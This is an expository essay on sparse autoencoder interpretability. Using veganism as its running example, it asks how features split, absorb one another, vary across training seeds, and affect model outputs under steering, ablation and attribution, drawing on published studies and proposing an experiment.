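The tests so far follow a single feature from one text to another. A model could link a vegan diet, a refusal to wear leather and an objection to factory farming through one broad veganism feature that is active on all three subjects. It could also have a cluster of narrow features, one for each subject, with similar directions. Or the narrow features might have nothing in common at the layer under study, and later layers might connect them only when a text requires it.

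These possibilities lead to different predictions.

| Picture | Activity on passages about veganism | Similarity of directions |
|---|---|---|
| One broad feature | The same feature is active on diet, leather and farming | There is only one direction |
| A cluster of narrow features | Different features are active on each subject | The diet and leather features are more alike than, say, the diet and bicycle features |
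| Narrow features that later layers connect | Different features are active on each subject | The diet and leather features are no more alike than features for unrelated subjects |

A dictionary could also contain a broad feature alongside narrow ones, so the pictures don't exclude each other.

### Measuring how close two features are

Researchers usually compare the directions of two features by their cosine similarity, which is the dot product divided by both lengths:

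$$\cos(\mathbf{a}, \mathbf{b}) = \frac{\mathbf{a} \cdot \mathbf{b}}{\lVert \mathbf{a} \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{b} \rVert}$$

It is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

For example, suppose that in four dimensions the diet feature is (3, 4, 0, 0), the leather feature is (3, 0, 4, 0) and the farming feature is (3, 0, 0, 4). The 3 represents what they share, perhaps the idea of not using animals, and the 4 represents what is particular to each. The dot product of diet and leather is 3 × 3 = 9, and each feature has length 5, so their cosine similarity is 9/25, or 0.36. The other two pairs have the same similarity.

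A similarity of 0.36 is much higher than we would expect from two random directions. The residual stream of Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 dimensions, and two random directions there are nearly at right angles, with a typical similarity of about 1/√2304, or 0.02. Real features are not random, so it would be fairer to compare diet and leather with pairs such as leather and bread.

Now suppose a smaller dictionary has room for only one feature to cover all three subjects. A natural direction for it is the average, (3, 1.33, 1.33, 1.33), which has a similarity of 0.76 with each narrow feature. The same activations could therefore produce one broad feature in a small dictionary and a cluster in a large one.

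### What lies near a feature

Templeton and colleagues took several features in Claude 3 Sonnet and used cosine similarity to measure how close other features were to each. The features nearest to the one for the Golden Gate Bridge represent places in San Francisco, such as Alcatraz. Features for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite are further away, and features for tourist attractions in other parts of the world, including the Isle of Skye, are further still. Features seem to be closer together when their subjects are more closely related.

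The features near an immunology feature form several clusters. One covers people with weakened immune systems, and others cover particular diseases, immune responses and techniques such as vaccination. A cluster for immunity outside medicine, such as legal and social immunity, sits well apart from the rest. Texts about vaccines seldom discuss legal immunity, so appearing in the same texts probably doesn't explain why these features are neighbours. They share both the word "immunity" and a rough idea of protection, and the neighbourhood alone doesn't show which of these makes them neighbours.

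A feature for inner conflict is a closer parallel to veganism, because its neighbours have less vocabulary in common. Among these neighbours, features for balancing trade-offs are near those for opposing principles and legal conflict, while features for emotional struggle, reluctance and guilt are farther away. A comparable map for veganism might have one region for food and others for clothing and farming. If the features for refusing leather were instead near those for handbags and upholstery, that would suggest any link to the vegan diet comes from later layers.

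These neighbourhoods are good evidence that a dictionary's geometry reflects meaning to some extent. But the researchers chose which ones to describe, and they displayed them on flat maps, which can't preserve every distance in the original high-dimensional space. Calculating the similarities between features is a more reliable way to judge how close they are than reading distances off a map.

### One San Francisco feature, or eleven

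Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco feature in the smallest of the three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, which has about a million features. In its place, they found two features in the dictionary with four million and eleven in the one with 34 million, each for something more specific. This is feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one broad feature with several narrower ones. The model was the same throughout, so the number of San Francisco features it appears to have depends on the dictionary size the researchers chose.

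A researcher's conclusion about veganism could also depend partly on the size of the dictionary. One researcher using a small dictionary might find a single feature active on food, leather and farming, and report that the model links these topics, while another using a larger dictionary for the same model might find eight narrow features and report that the model represents the topics separately.

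Larger dictionaries add new features as well as splitting old ones. Templeton and colleagues found a group of earthquake features near the San Francisco features in the two larger dictionaries, but none nearby in the smallest. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask, Bussmann and colleagues developed a way to tell new features from split ones. They trained eight dictionaries, with 768 to 98,304 features, on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. They then added single features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measured how well the smaller one rebuilt the activations. A feature that improved the reconstruction had added new information. If the reconstruction got worse, the smaller dictionary already covered that information, which was now included twice.

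In GPT-2, features with a similarity below about 0.7 to every feature in the smaller dictionary tended to improve the reconstruction, so the researchers counted them as new. (For Gemma 2 2B, the threshold was 0.4.) By the GPT-2 threshold, 657 of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary were missing from the smallest. One was for the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts had a similarity of only about 0.3. In the invented example, the broad veganism feature would match each of the narrow ones, with a similarity of 0.76, but the diet and leather features would not match each other.

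Some features in the larger dictionaries resembled several features in a smaller one. Leask and colleagues explain this with coloured shapes. To represent three colours and three shapes, a small dictionary can use six features, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger one can have nine features, one for each combination, so only one is active at a time. The sparsity penalty favours the second arrangement, even though it adds no information. This could mislead someone studying whether a model shares concepts across languages. If a large dictionary combined veganism with the language of the text, it would have one feature for veganism in English and another for veganism in Korean. The model would then seem not to share the concept between the two languages, even though a smaller dictionary might show that it does.

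To see whether features have parts, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the feature directions of a GPT-2 dictionary instead of on the model's activations. It rebuilt 49,152 directions from 2,304 simpler ones, using about four for each. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

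The parts are therefore informative, but they accounted for only 55% of the variation in the features' directions. The study also covered just two fairly small models and no very large dictionaries. Leask and colleagues conclude that SAEs don't find a unique, complete set of features that can't be divided further, but they still consider SAEs useful and suggest choosing the dictionary size to suit the task. For veganism, one size would not be enough, because a researcher who found a feature covering all the subjects in one dictionary would need to check what replaces it in larger and smaller ones. Finding one feature would also not show that the concept is a single unit, since that feature might break down into parts for food, animals, avoidance and words beginning with "v".

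### Text that the expected feature misses

The most direct evidence that several features can share a topic comes from a follow-up to the work on Claude 3 Sonnet. In the July edition of *Circuits Updates*, Turner, Jermyn and Batson (2024) examined how often the features for brain sciences, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions were active on text about those subjects. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate 160,000 passages from 0 to 10 for relevance to each concept, and kept those rated at least 9.

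The features were inactive on most of these passages. For example, the brain sciences feature did not respond anywhere in a passage rated 10 about nerve fibres failing to grow through scar tissue. The tourist attractions feature missed a description of Angkor Wat. Inaccurate labels may explain some of these failures. The brain sciences feature responds to discussions of neuroscience books and courses, so it may represent the academic field rather than nerve cells.

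Other features filled some of the gaps. One tended to be active close to the word "brain", often where the original feature was not. Another, for the history of tourist attractions, was active on every passage with a rating of 9 or more for that concept. Among the 50 features that responded to the most passages, different groups of features responded to different groups of passages. The researchers concluded that one feature's sensitivity does not show how well the whole dictionary represents a concept.

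This favours a cluster of features over one broad feature, at least for large topics. But Turner, Jermyn and Batson presented their results as preliminary, and the features they could interpret, even combined, did not account for every clear example. Part of the concept may be missing from the dictionary. In the same edition, Chris Olah compares very rare features to dark matter, because there may be a great many of them but current dictionaries may be too small to include them.

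### How a specific feature can absorb a general one

Absorption may explain some of these gaps. It happens when a specific idea always comes with a more general one, as vegan baking does with veganism.

Let (1, 0) be the direction for veganism in general and (0, 1) the direction for whatever is particular to vegan baking. A text about vegan baking has the activation (1, 1). Two features, each active at strength 1, can rebuild it. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, the sparsity penalty is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. A single vegan baking feature that points along (0.71, 0.71), has length 1 and is active at strength 1.41 also rebuilds (1, 1), apart from rounding, but the penalty is only 0.14. Training therefore favours the single feature, and the general veganism feature becomes inactive whenever the text is about baking. It would respond to vegan stews, menus and essays, but not to vegan cakes, and its label would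 not indicate this exception.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, first produced this effect with artificial data. They generated activations from four known features and trained an SAE with room for four. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When a specific feature occurred only alongside a general one, the SAE merged the general feature into its unit for the specific one, and its unit for the general feature didn't activate when both were present. It still recovered the two unrelated features perfectly.

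They then found the same thing in Gemma-2-2B with an easily checked concept, a word's first letter. One feature in layer 3 responds to words that start with "s", but not to "short", which activates a feature for that specific word instead. The "short" feature overlaps with the "starts with s" direction only about a fifth as much as the first feature does, but it is active about five times as strongly, so it contributes roughly the same amount. Setting the "short" feature to zero greatly weakened the model's ability to name the word's first letter. When they removed the "starts with s" part from the feature's direction and repeated the test, the effect disappeared, so this part had been supplying the letter.

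Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. Their figures are probably too low because they counted only clear cases. A simple linear probe trained on the same activations recognised first letters better than any single SAE feature. The information was available in the model, but the dictionary had divided it awkwardly among its features.

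For this reason, a veganism feature that doesn't activate on vegan cakes is poor evidence that the model fails to connect cakes with veganism. A researcher can check by training a probe on other passages about veganism and measuring the probe's similarity to the baking feature. In the example above, (0.71, 0.71) has a similarity of 0.71 with the general direction, which would reveal the absorbed part. Absorption is a less convincing explanation if the feature doesn't activate on leather. Most writing about leather has nothing to do with veganism, so a leather feature that included the veganism direction would make the reconstruction worse on those texts. Only a narrower feature, such as one for refusing leather on principle, could absorb the veganism direction without adding much reconstruction error.

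### Training the dictionary twice

If an SAE finds the features that the model uses, training it from different random starting weights should produce the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on Pythia 160M, a small open model. They trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 features, on the same data in the same order, and changed only the random seed that sets the starting weights. They then paired each feature in one SAE with a unique partner in the other to make the average similarity as high as possible, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder weights. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

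The first two dictionaries for the Pythia model shared only 42% of their features. The researchers also trained seven more for the same model, and on average about 35% of the features in one dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. In a dictionary of about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, 30% of the features were shared.

Shared features had better labels on average, but some unshared features were also meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1. A researcher who finds no veganism feature in one dictionary might therefore find one in a dictionary trained with a different seed. This is a particular concern for a subject as uncommon as veganism, because rare features were less likely to be shared.

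The overlap fell with larger dictionaries and rose with longer training. SAEs trained with the older sparsity penalty, which Templeton and colleagues also used, were more stable than newer ones that allow a fixed number of active features. Earlier researchers had found that smaller GPT-2 dictionaries trained with the older penalty shared more than 90% of their features. The Pythia and Llama results therefore don't show how stable the Claude 3 Sonnet features are, though the enormous size of Sonnet's dictionaries is a reason for caution.

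Training dictionaries with the same seed can make their features misleadingly similar. Researchers at Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that they had used one seed for every dictionary in Gemma Scope, their open collection for the Gemma 2 models. If the Gemma Scope dictionaries for two layers have matching veganism features, some of the similarity may come from the shared seed.

More recent results partly support SAEs. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in an independently trained dictionary, across several models, layers, dictionary sizes and types of SAE. The stable features carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and to predict text. Removing the unstable features made little difference, and most of them responded to uncommon surface details of the text.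 Their individual directions varied across training runs, but they tended to fall within the same limited regions of the activation space.

Two seeds could produce different features that describe the same activations, just as any point on a map can be described by its distance north and east or by its distance north-east and north-west. The two descriptions cover the same area but have no direction in common. One seed might produce one feature for vegan food and one for vegan clothing. A different seed might produce one for avoiding animal products and one that separates food from clothing. Both pairs could describe the same activations, but only the second would seem to contain a broad veganism feature. If this is common, the question of whether one feature or several link the ideas may have no fixed answer for a given model. It would be safer to look for a region of the space that reappears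 with every seed and test whether it covers all the subjects.

### What random models and random directions can achieve

A good label does not necessarily show that a feature represents something the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this by training SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, whose learned weights had been replaced with random numbers. Llama 3.1 70B then labelled 100 features per SAE and used each label to predict whether highlighted words in new passages activated the feature.

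In the larger models, the labels scored about as well for random weights as for trained ones. The difference between the two was larger in the smallest models, and Bricken and colleagues had also found a clear difference in their one-layer model. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, so that even the word "vegan" had no consistent representation, and label scores fell to roughly chance.

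An SAE can find features with accurate labels even in a model with random weights, partly because every occurrence of a word such as "vegan" still starts from the same vector and the later layers don't entirely scramble it. The SAE can then find a feature for that word, and "the word 'vegan'" is an accurate label for it. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activated each feature. In random models, most features responded to one token or a few, and this did not change much with depth. In trained models, features responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. The researchers argue only that average label scores don't prove SAEs find more in a trained model, and stress that they aren't claiming SAEs find nothing more.

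This result barely weakens the evidence for sharing across languages and contexts. Nothing in a random model would make the directions for "vegan" and "비건" similar, let alone connect oat milk with battery cages. But the result does mean that label scores are almost no evidence of a link, which makes the passages that express veganism without using the word more important. Running the same passages through a random copy of the model would show how much of a feature's response occurs without training. The researcher should search the random copy's dictionary for its best veganism feature in the same way, because the best of many thousands of features can look good by luck.

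Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model but made part of the SAE random. In one version, the feature directions were fixed at random values, so training could adjust only when each feature was active and how strongly. In a looser version, each direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. In a third, the encoder weights were fixed at random values instead. The researchers report that, for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, these restricted SAEs nearly matched fully trained ones. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 for the quality of labels, 0.69 against 0.72 for how well individual features picked out known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted edits to the model's knowledge.

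Similarity between directions can be meaningful even though random directions do almost as well. In the softer version, a direction of length 1 that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still have a component of 0.6 perpendicular to it. If the diet and leather features both have that component in the same direction, their similarity is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, the same as in the example at the start. Directions that never change have only the similarities that the starting weights happened to give them, so they could not produce the orderly neighbourhoods of the San Francisco or immunology features. Those neighbourhoods are therefore evidence of structure that the usual scores don't measure.

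Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. Some features were much more common than others, as in real text. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, and the best recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. Unlike real concepts, the artificial features had no meaningful relations to each other, so the percentages may not carry over to language models. Still, the results are another reason to expect SAEs to have trouble with rare concepts, and to doubt that a dictionary is complete just because it reconstructs activations well.

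### Do the ideas just appear on the same pages?

A feature that is active on vegan food, leather and factory farming could still track the topic rather than the reason that connects the ideas, even if it reappears with every seed and scores far above every random baseline. A model could learn a topic feature because recognising a vegan website helps it predict the next word. After "leather", for instance, "alternatives" becomes more likely and "sofa" less likely. A feature that meant roughly "this sounds like a vegan website" would be active on all three subjects, and might even be active on Korean text if Korean vegans write about the same things.

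A cluster of narrow features has the same problem. In the example, the diet, leather and farming features each have a 3 in the same position. That 3 could equally represent avoiding the use of animals or the style and vocabulary of one community. Cosine similarity measures how much the directions share but not what the shared part represents.

Co-occurrence can't explain every abstract feature. The addition feature in Claude 3 Sonnet distinguished two programs that used the same symbols but whose functions did different things. But functions that add follow a strict rule, whereas a model could predict text about veganism quite well from the topic alone. The topic should therefore be the default explanation for a veganism feature until a test rules it out.

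The neutral controls proposed earlier, such as a guide to tanning, would help, but each covers only one subject. Other texts can separate the usual vocabulary from the reason more sharply:

- A farming magazine argues that selling hides as well as meat reduces waste. It connects farms, food and leather, but through a different reason.
- A man follows a vegan diet to lower his cholesterol and mentions his new leather boots. The word "vegan" is there, but the reason isn't.
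- The people of an invented island refuse the milk and hides of an invented animal because it can't consent to their use. The reason is there, but almost none of the usual vocabulary.

The farming magazine is a better control than a farmer's reply to a vegan campaign. The reply would have to state the vegan argument to reject it, so a feature for that argument should be active on the reply too. The island story should be paired with a version in which the islanders refuse the same milk and hides because these products carry a disease. The two versions can be identical except for the clause that gives the reason, and the researcher should measure the feature's activation after that clause.

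Suppose the researcher writes many texts of each kind and averages the feature's activation (the numbers are invented):

| | Vegan reason | No vegan reason |
|---|---|---|
| Usual vocabulary | 8 | 7 |
| Little of the usual vocabulary | 2 | 1 |

Adding the vocabulary raises the activation by 6, whether or not the reason is present, while adding the reason raises it by only 1. This feature therefore responds mostly to the topic, even though its average activation is highest on texts that express the vegan reason in the usual words. If the 7 and the 2 were swapped, adding the reason would raise the activation by 6 and adding the vocabulary would raise it by 1, and the feature would be a good candidate for the wider link.

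For a cluster of narrow features, the researcher can apply the same test to the direction they share. In the invented example, this direction is (1, 0, 0, 0), and the activation along it replaces the feature's activation in the table.

Even a feature that passes would represent only part of how the ideas are related. Its activation is a single number, which can indicate that the vegan reason is present but not who holds it or what it applies to. In one story a vegan criticises a tanner for selling hides, and in another a tanner criticises a vegan for telling him not to. Both stories could activate features for veganism, leather and criticism to much the same degree. Tracking who objects to what requires something more than a set of active features, such as a way to tie each feature to the right person.

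## Does the model use these features to produce its answers?

A feature could activate on veganism in every language and every kind of text and still have no effect on what the model writes. If the next word in a vegan recipe is "tablespoons", for example, the model can predict it without using the fact that the dish is vegan, and later layers may not use the feature.

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) define part of a model as representing a concept if it both becomes active on instances of the concept and, when changed, changes the role the concept plays in the output. A few earlier experiments bear on the second condition. Swapping features changed a model's answer about the opposite of "small", changing grammar features altered translations, and turning down the code error feature made a model ignore a bug. How much such results prove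 depends on how the researchers changed the feature.

### Steering, ablation and attribution

To steer a model, researchers fix a feature at a chosen strength while the model runs. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, set out the steps. The SAE reads the activation vector $\mathbf{x}$, and the researchers replace the strength of feature $i$ with a value $\alpha$. The decoder rebuilds the vector from the edited strengths. The researchers then add back the original reconstruction error, so the edit doesn't delete whatever the SAE had failed to capture. Everything except the edited feature cancels out, which leaves

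$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \left(\alpha - f_i(\mathbf{x})\right)\mathbf{w}^{\text{dec}}_i$$

The remaining layers then run on $\mathbf{x}'$ instead of $\mathbf{x}$. Some researchers skip the SAE at this stage and add a fixed multiple of the feature's direction to $\mathbf{x}$.

Ablation is the same operation with $\alpha$ set to zero. It removes the feature's contribution, so it has no effect on text where the feature is inactive.

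Attribution estimates the effect of ablation without carrying it out. The researcher picks two possible next tokens, $t$ and $b$, with scores $\ell_t$ and $\ell_b$, and calculates how much a tiny push along the feature's direction would change the gap between them:

$$A_i = f_i(\mathbf{x}) \; \mathbf{w}^{\text{dec}}_i \cdot \nabla_{\mathbf{x}}\left(\ell_t - \ell_b\right)$$

If a feature has a strength of 4 and each unit increase widens the gap by 0.5, its attribution is 2. Computing attributions is much faster than ablation, which needs a separate run of the model for every active feature at every token. In the cases that Templeton and colleagues studied in detail, the two measures correlated at 0.8.

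| Method | What a clear effect shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Later layers respond to the direction in a way that fits the label | Whether they respond to it at ordinary strengths |
| Ablation | The output on this prompt depended on the feature | Information that other features also carry |
| Attribution | The feature probably matters to the choice between two tokens | Effects that aren't proportional to the feature's strength |

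Ablation has a serious limitation when used to study veganism. If a model has separate features for vegan food and for avoiding animal products, and either is enough to answer a question, removing just one won't change the answer, so testing them one at a time will make both look useless.

### The bridge at ten times its maximum

The best-known steering result comes from the Golden Gate Bridge feature. When Templeton and colleagues set it to ten times its maximum activation, Claude 3 Sonnet began to identify itself as the bridge. For 24 hours in May 2024, Anthropic let the public talk to a version of the model with this feature turned up. When asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. It responded to a request for a love story with one about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

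The researchers had named the feature by reading texts that activate it. When they changed it in conversations where it was inactive, the model wrote about the bridge the feature was named after instead of producing nonsense, which is good evidence that the label is right. A milder setting of another feature had a milder effect. When they set the transit infrastructure feature to five times its maximum, the model advised walking across a bridge to reach a nearby grocery store, instead of walking there.

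Setting the feature to ten times its maximum gives much weaker evidence about how the model normally works, since no ordinary text had pushed the feature anywhere near that level. In the earlier two-dimensional example, (1, 0) stands for a vegan diet and (0, 1) for leather, and a text has the activation (2, 1). If 2 is the diet feature's maximum, setting it to ten times that gives (20, 1). Models usually rescale the vector to a standard length before each layer processes it, so the leather component falls from about 45% of the vector's length to 5%. The model may then write about vegan food mainly because the vector contains little else.

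A feature that only raised the score of the word "bridge" could also produce many of the same answers. So the demonstration shows that later layers can respond to the feature's direction, but not that the model uses the feature when someone asks how to get around San Francisco.

Lindsey and colleagues had a similar problem in Claude 3.5 Haiku with features that affect whether the model answers a question or responds that it doesn't know. They had to set the features high relative to their normal activity to get interesting effects. Turning up the features for unfamiliar names also failed to make the model decline a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan. They took these results as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism.

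### Kobe Bryant and the capital of California

Ablation stays closer to the model's normal operation because it only removes features that are already active. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, which the model correctly completes with "Sacramento". They removed each active feature in turn and measured how the likelihood of "Sacramento" changed relative to "Albany", the next most likely state capital.

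The five features with the largest effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and Bryant's team, the Los Angeles Lakers. The sentence doesn't mention California, Los Angeles or the Lakers, so the model must have supplied these itself.

The Lakers feature ranked only 70th by activation, the California feature 97th and the Los Angeles feature 162nd. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared with eight of the ten with the highest attributions. A researcher who looked for a veganism feature by listing the most active features on a passage about leather could easily miss the ones that affect the answer.

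The researchers then asked for the biggest rival of Bryant's team (answer: the Boston Celtics). The Bryant and Lakers features still had the largest effects, but the California and Los Angeles features now had little. These last two features therefore affect the answer when they are relevant to the question, not whenever the text is about Bryant. A veganism feature should show the same pattern, affecting the answer to a question about whether someone would buy leather boots but not to one about how to polish them.

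Templeton and colleagues call the example "somewhat cherry-picked". With a different token in place of "Albany", the method sometimes picked out vaguer features, such as ones for trivia questions. On some other prompts, it found mostly features for the input or output words. Ronge and colleagues add that the example doesn't show how the features interact, such as whether the Lakers feature activates the California one.

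A later experiment partly filled that gap. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the ones that prompt the model to name a capital. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, taken from a prompt about Oakland, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. The model also seemed to link Dallas directly to Austin, alongside the two-step route through Texas. Similarly, a model could have learned that vegans avoid leather as an isolated fact, and answer some questions about boots without using a wider concept.

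### A diagnosis that the prompt never names

The model can infer Texas from a single word, but it would have to infer veganism in a passage about farming from several clues together. The closest published parallel is a medical case in the same study. Lindsey and colleagues described to Claude 3.5 Haiku a 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure was 162/98 and her liver enzymes were slightly raised. The researchers asked the model which one other symptom to ask about.

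The model's two most likely answers were visual disturbances and protein in the urine. Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that involves high blood pressure. The prompt doesn't contain the word "preeclampsia", but features for it were active. Some of these features normally respond most strongly to the word itself, others to descriptions of the symptoms, and others to any discussion of the condition.

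The attribution graph suggested how the preeclampsia features became active. Features for pregnancy contributed by far the most, followed by those for blood pressure and then those for the other symptoms. The preeclampsia features in turn activated features for further symptoms, including the two the model was most likely to name. A separate group of features represented disorders of the bile ducts and gallbladder, which could also explain some of the reported symptoms.

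To test the graph, the researchers inhibited the preeclampsia features by setting each one to a negative multiple of its original strength, which is harsher than ablation. Features for the associated symptoms became inactive, and the model's most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, a common symptom of the gallbladder disorders. Such a harsh intervention might damage the model, but a damaged model would be unlikely to move to a sensible question about the next most plausible diagnosis.

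The researchers present this as one brief case with textbook symptoms. The graph describes a simplified replacement for the model, so only the intervention shows what the real model does. In another of their cases, about a man with swollen ankles and shortness of breath, the model suggested asking about chest pain. The graph didn't make clear whether the model chose that symptom because it helps distinguish two heart conditions.

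The case could be adapted fairly easily to veganism. A prompt could describe a guest who visited a battery farm, stopped buying eggs and gave away her leather boots, then ask which one other ingredient to check for before cooking for her. A model that combines these clues into veganism might answer "honey". If inhibiting its veganism features changed the answer to "mayonnaise", which is something to check for when a guest only avoids eggs, that would resemble the change from visual disturbances to decreased appetite.

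### Side effects

Other results make it harder to draw conclusions about one concept from a successful intervention. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) steered 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet related to social bias and political views, and measured the effects with standard tests. At settings between −5 and 5, the model did about as well as usual on general knowledge, but beyond that range its accuracy dropped sharply.

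Within the range, many features had the expected effect. Turning up a feature for opposition to abortion increased the share of anti-abortion answers by 50%. But a feature for awareness of gender bias raised the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%, although the feature doesn't necessarily respond to text about age bias. The anti-abortion feature also raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature about immigration changed it by only 3.9%.

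Anthropic concludes that a feature's effects need not match the contexts in which it is active. The gender bias result also shows that a feature's label can identify the right subject without indicating the direction of its effect. A feature labelled "ethical concerns about animal products" might make a model more likely to defend leather, if the feature represents the debate about those products.

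Some of these side effects may come from the model's own associations. Opposition to abortion and opposition to immigration often appear together in political writing. In a limited comparison, Anthropic found that steering with prompts had similar side effects to steering with features. The same could happen with veganism, which people often associate with environmentalism and left-wing politics. If changing a veganism feature affected answers about recycling or voting as well as leather, the effect on leather might come from a stereotype of vegans rather than their reasons for being vegan.

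### How fragile is steering?

The results also depend on the settings. Ronge and colleagues repeated some of the Claude 3 Sonnet experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, the model with the public leather feature, using one dictionary of about 33,000 features for each of its 32 layers. Steering worked well in their main example, which used a coffee feature in layer 18 that responded to English, German and Japanese text about coffee. The model's answer to a question about its favourite drink changed from a margarita without steering to coffee at a steering strength of 2.

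Other features were less cooperative:

- **Strength.** A feature for the health effects of coffee changed the favourite drink to coffee at a strength of 5. At 6 the model named hot tea first and mentioned coffee only afterwards. At 8 its grammar began to break down.
- **Neighbouring ideas.** A tennis feature changed the favourite sport from baseball to soccer at a strength of 1, and to tennis only at 2.
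- **Layers.** Steering worked best in the middle of the model. In early layers it tended to produce chaos, and in late layers it had little effect.
- **Spelling.** A feature in layer 29 labelled "references to coffee" also responded to "coffin". Turned down, it made the model write "casket" in a sentence about a funeral.

The coffin feature's response and effect agree perfectly, so it meets both parts of the definition, but as a feature for the letters "coff" rather than for coffee. A supposed veganism feature could likewise meet both parts while representing only the letters "veg".

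Ronge and colleagues chose these examples and don't estimate how common such failures are. They argue that a few easily found failures are enough to worry anyone who wants to use steering for safety. That argument is reasonable for safety but weaker here, because one reliable veganism feature would be enough to answer the question, however many bad features surrounded it. They also object that a feature may leave general knowledge intact only because it has little effect. The shifts in political answers show that this isn't true of every feature in Anthropic's safe range.

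The result of an intervention also depends on the token at which researchers make it. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet, Lindsey and colleagues could change the couplet's final word by steering the features for planned rhymes, but only at the line break before the second line. If an intervention on a veganism feature fails, the researcher may simply have tried it at the wrong token.

### Would a simpler method do better?

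Training an SAE to find a direction takes far more compute than training a linear probe on a few labelled examples or taking the difference between the average activations on two sets of texts. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods on 500 concepts in two sizes of Gemma 2. The concepts came from Neuronpedia's labels, and a language model wrote 144 training passages for each.

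The tests covered two abilities, detection and steering. For detection, each method had to distinguish new passages that contained the concept from passages that didn't, including some that used a related word in a different sense. The score is the chance that a random passage with the concept ranks above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. For steering, a language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that included the concept but ignored the instruction would get zero.

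| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting the model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of extra training | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature whose label names the concept | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with the training passages | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

The linear probe, the clearest example of the difference between response and influence, was among the best methods for detecting a concept but among the worst for making the model write about it. A direction can separate two sets of texts very well even if later layers don't respond to it.

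In the two SAE rows, using labelled passages to choose the feature improved detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering. Much of the original weakness in detection therefore lay in the features' labels, which Wu and colleagues say often miss high-level abstractions.

A detection method based on word counts, which ignores meaning, scored 0.914 on average. In layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, which contains the most promising public veganism feature, it scored 0.931, compared with 0.911 for the best-chosen SAE features. The passages evidently contained plenty of telltale vocabulary, so this test can't show that any of the methods detects an idea without its usual words.

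Jørgensen and Hansen responded to the steering result in May 2026. They suspected that SAEs had done badly because of poor labels, so they found new labels using posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions by topic. They matched each tag to the features that were active on many of its posts and few others. After removing rare tags and features with little apparent influence on output, they kept the 50 best matches and tested 20 steering strengths for each feature in two layers of the larger Gemma model.

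On several forums, the features steered about as well as LoRA, which had scored about 0.6 on that model. The features still did worse than prompting. Dropping the filter for influence made only a modest difference, so even when Jørgensen and Hansen picked features almost entirely by what they respond to, the features usually had a matching effect. This gives more reason than AxBench to expect that a good veganism feature would also affect the output. However, Jørgensen and Hansen tested the best matches for popular topics such as baseball, and veganism is rarer and more abstract.

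These scores measure how well someone can control a model with a feature, which doesn't directly show whether the model uses that feature. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as controlled damage. A model could depend on a veganism feature to answer questions about boots even if turning that feature up produced clumsy essays. The comparison does show that we can't assume an SAE feature is the direction the model uses, so any test of use should include a simpler alternative.

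### An experiment for veganism

A good test would use questions that a model can answer correctly only by connecting one part of veganism to another. For example:

> Mina gave up meat, eggs and milk because she thinks it is wrong to use animals. The shop has the same boots in canvas and in leather. She buys the ones made of

A matching version says that Mina gave up the same foods because they upset her stomach. The boots are also the same, and neither version contains the word "vegan". The researcher would need native speakers to write perhaps 100 such pairs in each of English, Spanish and Korean. The pairs would need to vary the order of the materials and include wool, silk and down as well as leather.

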